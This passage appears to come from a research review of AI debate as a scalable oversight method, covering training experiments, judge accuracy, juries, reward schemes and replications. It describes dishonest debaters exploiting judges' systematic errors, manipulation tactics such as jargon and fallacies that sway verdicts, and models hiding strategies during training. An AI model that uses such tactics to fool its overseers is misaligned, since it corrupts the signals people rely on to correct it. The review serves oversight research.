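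The estimator was trained after every round of debates to give accurate probabilities, and the prover was updated after every fifth round. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities did not steadily improve. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its outputs also barely changed, as shown by KL divergence, the usual measure of how far training has changed a model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better.

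Guan and Hou relate these results to the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes a well-calibrated estimator, but this one often answered near 50%. It assumes stable arguments, but the prover's subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support. It assumes that each side responds well to the other, but the prover hardly changed. It also assumes reliable final judgments, but the rewards were only weakly related to correctness. These problems reinforced one another, since vague subclaims are hard to judge and the estimator learns little from noisy judgments.

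The evidence is too weak to support Guan and Hou's conclusion that the failure was structural and not merely a matter of scale. The 1B prover received only about 20 updates in at most 100 rounds of training, too few to show what behavior the protocol's incentives produce. Guan and Hou themselves list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes of the failure. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

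The results do not contradict the theorem either, because it guarantees nothing about training. They show that the small models could not yet perform the basic tasks. Guan and Hou propose training the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable, then freezing it while the prover learns. If the prover still failed against a good estimator, that would be better evidence of a problem with the incentives.

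### Why good labels and good training can differ

In the Qwen result, the proposer improved even though the judge's verdicts got worse. This can happen because reinforcement learning often compares several attempts at one problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. A judge that scores every attempt too low may label individual answers poorly, but it can still be useful in training if it gives the correct attempts higher rewards than the incorrect ones.

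Suppose 75% of solutions are correct, and after a fierce critique the judge accepts 12% of the correct ones and 4% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right only 33% of the time, far worse than accepting everything. But correct solutions earn three times as much reward on average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this with a simple quantity:

J = share of correct solutions accepted − share of wrong solutions accepted

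In their model, training improves accuracy whenever J is above zero, and errors mainly slow it down. Here J is 0.08, so the proposer would improve slowly. If J were negative, training would make the proposer less accurate.

The opposite case is a judge that labels solutions accurately but provides a poor training signal. For example, a judge might be right 95% of the time but accept any solution containing a fake endorsement. If only one solution in 1,000 contains one, the flaw hardly affects the labels. Training makes such solutions more common because the judge always accepts them, and J falls as they spread. *Checking the Checkers* notes that this happens only if the model can find the flaw. A critic that exposes the trick might add almost nothing to the judge's accuracy at the start of training but a great deal later.

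The size of the reward differences matters too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training can be very slow even with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly, if it gives likely answers nearly equal scores. The minimum training time in their theorem scales as the variance of the rewards to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance to an eighth doubles that minimum. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training with a less accurate reward model sometimes worked better than training with the true reward, because the less accurate model's scores were further apart.

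Tests of labelling therefore cannot settle whether debate is useful for training. Elasky and colleagues, who measured only labelling, found that rebuttals hardly changed the labels, but they declined to infer that rebuttals would be useless in training. The DeepMind results support their caution, since a rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge but helped when the judge was weaker.

How much the judge's errors matter also depends on how debate is used after training. Kenton and colleagues intend to keep only the proposer's first answer, so they can tolerate a critic that lies as long as the proposer's answers improve. A developer who also wants to use debates to catch bad answers after deployment would need the judge to be right about each answer.

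## How researchers have changed their methods

Debate researchers have changed how they control for bias, compare protocols, prepare judges and check earlier results. They now commonly control for the order and length of arguments. Most of the other changes are recent proposals that few researchers seem to have adopted.

### The gaps in October 2024

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from October 2024, Julian Michael listed the field's remaining problems. Most of the gains had come from reading comprehension, and Google DeepMind's tests without a hidden text had been disappointing. Experiments had made supervisors more accurate, but the aim was to make the trained models more accurate. Models were poor at debating and judging. Michael expected debate to need as much human feedback as developers already used to train assistants. Researchers had done little work on how to choose between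 two wrong answers in a way that improves the model.

The training gap has narrowed the most. Kenton and colleagues trained a model through debate, which made its own answers more accurate. Their judge graded one solution at a time, so it never had to choose between two wrong answers. But if every attempt at a problem is wrong, the most convincing one can still earn the highest reward.

Researchers have also tested debate on programs, puzzles and unfamiliar technologies, with mixed results. They have made less progress on human feedback. Kenton's study used a model as the judge, and the recent studies by Carro and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues used human judges but involved no training.

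Michael also doubted that honesty would be enough for alignment, because people often misstate what they want or want things they would later regret. Debate experiments that score answers against an answer key cannot address this problem.

### Shared controls, code and datasets

In their 2024 paper, which includes recommendations for running debates, Khan and colleagues swapped the order of answers, limited length, and avoided using the answer key to prepare the experiment. They chose debaters' prompts by how often the debaters won rather than by the judge's accuracy. They also cut 30 trainee human judges to 21 based on how often the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. Selecting judges or prompts for accuracy requires an answer key, so the resulting gains may not carry over to questions nobody can check.

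Other teams have adopted some of these controls. Carro and colleagues used each debate in both orders and limited turns to 100 words. Elasky and colleagues always showed the judge the critic's speech second when both sides spoke at once, so not all proposer-and-critic debates use the order swap.

Results are also hard to compare because teams write their own code and choose different baselines. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues released a Python library, SOlib, to make comparisons easier. A researcher writes a protocol as a short program, then chooses the models and a set of questions with known answers. The library simulates a model arguing for the correct answer and for the wrong one. It then calculates the agent score difference (ASD), which is how much higher the model scores when it argues for the correct answer.

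SOlib can also estimate how often a model would choose the correct answer if it responded to this reward:

share of correct answers = 1 / (1 + e^(−ASD/β))

The model responds more strongly to the reward when β is smaller. If the ASD is 0.29, the model chooses the correct answer 57% of the time when β is 1 and 95% when β is 0.1. When β is very large, it chooses the correct answer 50% of the time, as in assigned consultancy. Varying β avoids assuming that future advisers will be as honest as today's, which is a weakness of open consultancy as a baseline.

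The scores still depend on how well current models imitate dishonest ones when told to. The main 2026 studies also use other measures, such as macro-F1.

Most answer keys mark a solution only as right or wrong, so a judge can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason and still get full marks. This happened in Arcadia Alignment's random-walk example, where the critic's own answer was also wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with specific errors. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the artificial language Lojban.

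These annotations help explain why judges do worse on harder questions. The judges may be making more random mistakes, or debaters on both sides may be winning with bad arguments, which training would then reinforce. Accuracy could fall equally in both cases, but researchers can use the annotations to check whether the winning debater found the real error. Such annotation has not become standard practice, and Kenton and colleagues still marked only final answers.

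### Testing and training the judge

Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers run a check before using debate to label answers on a new task. The check tests whether the critic marks solutions more accurately than the judge does alone, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims or just repeats them. It requires a sample of solutions already known to be right or wrong. With 100 solutions and error rates of 22% for the judge and 11% for the critic, the margin of error on the 11-point difference is about 10 points if their errors are unrelated, so a reliable check could need several hundred solutions.

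Tasks that need debate often have no such labels, so developers would have to run the check on easier problems and hope that the result also holds for the harder ones. The rule behind the check is also based on only five pairs of models. Carro and colleagues later used the rule to help explain their null results, but they had chosen their judges from general leaderboards.

Another recommendation is to train the judge. It comes from a 2026 experiment that updated the 2018 pixel game. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only 4 of an image's 36 squares. In consultancy, a program that could see the whole image named the image's subject and chose all four squares. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four. The main measure was how often the first program named the subject correctly.

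The first judge had trained only on random squares. The strongest consultant often convinced this judge of a wrong answer by showing it misleading squares, and debate scored 5 to 23 points higher than consultancy on all six sets of images. But debate was never more than 3 points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random squares. When the researchers trained judges on the squares the programs actually chose, debate's advantage disappeared. On handwritten digits, with a judge that also saw the program's answer, consultancy scored 94.4% and the best form of debate scored 94.1%.

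The researchers concluded that the opponent had mainly stopped the consultant from exploiting an untrained judge. They recommend training the judge on the protocol it will use, and training it to give a probability for each possible answer. When they instead trained a judge to say whether the program's claim was correct, the program's accuracy usually fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

Teams at Anthropic and New York University had already trained judges for debates about stories. Kenton and colleagues chose not to train theirs because they wanted to imitate an older model supervising a newer one. If developers supervise models this way, protecting an untrained judge is a real benefit. Training a judge also requires correct answers, and people can be trained only to a limited extent. The image experiment had no verbal arguments, so it could not test whether an explanation helps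 a judge reason.

### Juries against judge hacking

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) warn in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk.

People make systematic errors when judging debates. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side of debates about detective stories to use tactics such as jargon and logical fallacies. People's verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was right or wrong. The team kept only rewrites that swayed at least one model judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than others (48% versus 63%), which suggests that warnings might help.

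A jury helps most when its members make different mistakes. By a formula that Yang and colleagues use, five judges who are each right 70% of the time reach these scores by majority vote:

| Correlation between errors | Majority correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 72% |

Voting can also make a successful trick more effective. If a trick fools each of five independent judges 60% of the time, it fools a majority of them 68% of the time.

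Carro and colleagues found some evidence that diversity helps when judges discuss a case. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, the figures were 11% and 28%. But the team did not test voting in mixed panels, and its debaters could not search for claims that would fool a particular panel.

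Judges' confidence may be useful too. The UK's AI Security Institute has asked researchers to study whether training should give more weight to confident judges. In the experiments by Carro's team, people were right 61% of the time after a debate, but the 28% who were most confident were right 75% of the time.

### Whether the critic may agree

In an online discussion of the study by Elasky and colleagues, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that it did not test adversarial debate. The critic could agree with the proposer, and both could read the reasoning behind the critic's choice. The researcher called this a "scaffolded grader", meaning a marking system with extra steps, and argued that oversight research needs to test real opponents.

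The team accepted that its format was not adversarial. It had let the critic agree so that the comparison with open consultancy would be as fair as possible. It planned to train models on both kinds of debate. In its proposed reward scheme, one side wins and the other loses when they disagree. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and otherwise neither gets anything.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the judge is always right. A critic that thinks a solution has probability q of being correct expects

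reward for agreeing = −(1 − q)

reward for attacking = 1 − 2q

The critic should therefore agree only when q is above two-thirds. But if it can also persuade the judge to reject correct solutions half the time, attacking is always at least as good as agreeing, so a critic trained against a judge it can exploit may attack every solution, even when it is allowed to agree. The scheme also needs a way to detect when both sides are wrong.

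The objection is weaker if debate is used only to label answers, because a critic that honestly agrees gives the judge useful information. But a study of such critics cannot show how debate works when the critic tries to mislead the judge.

The same researcher worried that macro-F1 had favoured debate, so the team recalculated its results with a measure on which guessing scores zero, no matter how often the judge approves solutions. Debate's advantage over consultancy remained significant in five of the eight pairings tested by then.

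### What the debate safety case still needs

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* summarizes one by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025). They argue that debate could train a system to be honest if three other conditions held:

- Training explores enough strategies that the model cannot keep important ones hidden.
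- Researchers solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.
- The human judgments used in training are good enough.

Continued training during use would then keep the system honest enough for settings where individual mistakes do little harm.

The argument also assumes that debate provides a trustworthy reward, and the failures to transfer bear most directly on this assumption. Debaters in the hidden-story experiments could quote a fact that the judge had no other way to learn. On logic puzzles, judges sometimes heard a correct refutation and still chose the wrong answer. The gains on code and puzzles are more relevant, but they depended on which models were used, and software could check the answers. Debate experiments have barely covered tasks without a single checkable answer, such as research advice, and UK AISI has called for benchmarks on them.

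Random mistakes by judges mostly slow training, but the model can exploit consistent ones. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses protocol changes that might partly reduce this problem.

There is little evidence on the other conditions. The proposer that Kenton and colleagues trained soon ignored an instruction to give wrong answers, but this is weak evidence of how a model that deliberately hides a strategy during training would behave. There is a mathematical proof that prover-estimator debate guards against obfuscation, but the small models trained on it barely learned. No published debate experiment appears to have tested continuing to train models while they are in use.

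### Preregistration and replication

No group of laboratories appears to have jointly replicated a debate result. Preregistration, in which researchers fix their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data, is also rare. Liu and colleagues preregistered their detective-story experiment, but it was a new study rather than a replication.

One small team has come closest to a preregistered replication, with a series of tests of its own pilot. *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes* (Maiorino) reports retests of the finding that a judge can become less accurate when it is allowed to ask another model to check a few facts about an invented world.

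| Test | Increase in judge's errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Pilot | 7.2 points (4.6 to 10.2) |
| Same debates, software errors fixed | 3.4 (1.3 to 5.9) |
| New debates | 3.9 (2.2 to 5.7) |
| Those new debates, judged again by two models | 3.8 (1.8 to 5.8) |
| New questions, seven judges | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.1) |

Software errors caused about half the original effect. The program recorded every "not addressed" reply as "no" and garbled nearly all the judge's questions. The later drop to 0.8 points is harder to explain, because the team changed the questions, debaters and judges at the same time. Most of the judges in the last test were strong and made few mistakes even without fact-checking.

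Preregistration did not prevent every problem. In the third test, the team meant to have each debate judged twice, with the answers' positions swapped the second time. A software fault kept the positions the same, which the team discovered only after completing its analysis. In a trial run before the last test, the judges made too few errors, which triggered the preregistered stopping rule. The team disclosed this and continued with a stronger model on the dishonest side. About one in ten of that test's fact-checking questions also broke or may have broken the rules, so Maiorino calls the remaining effect "suggestive, not settled".
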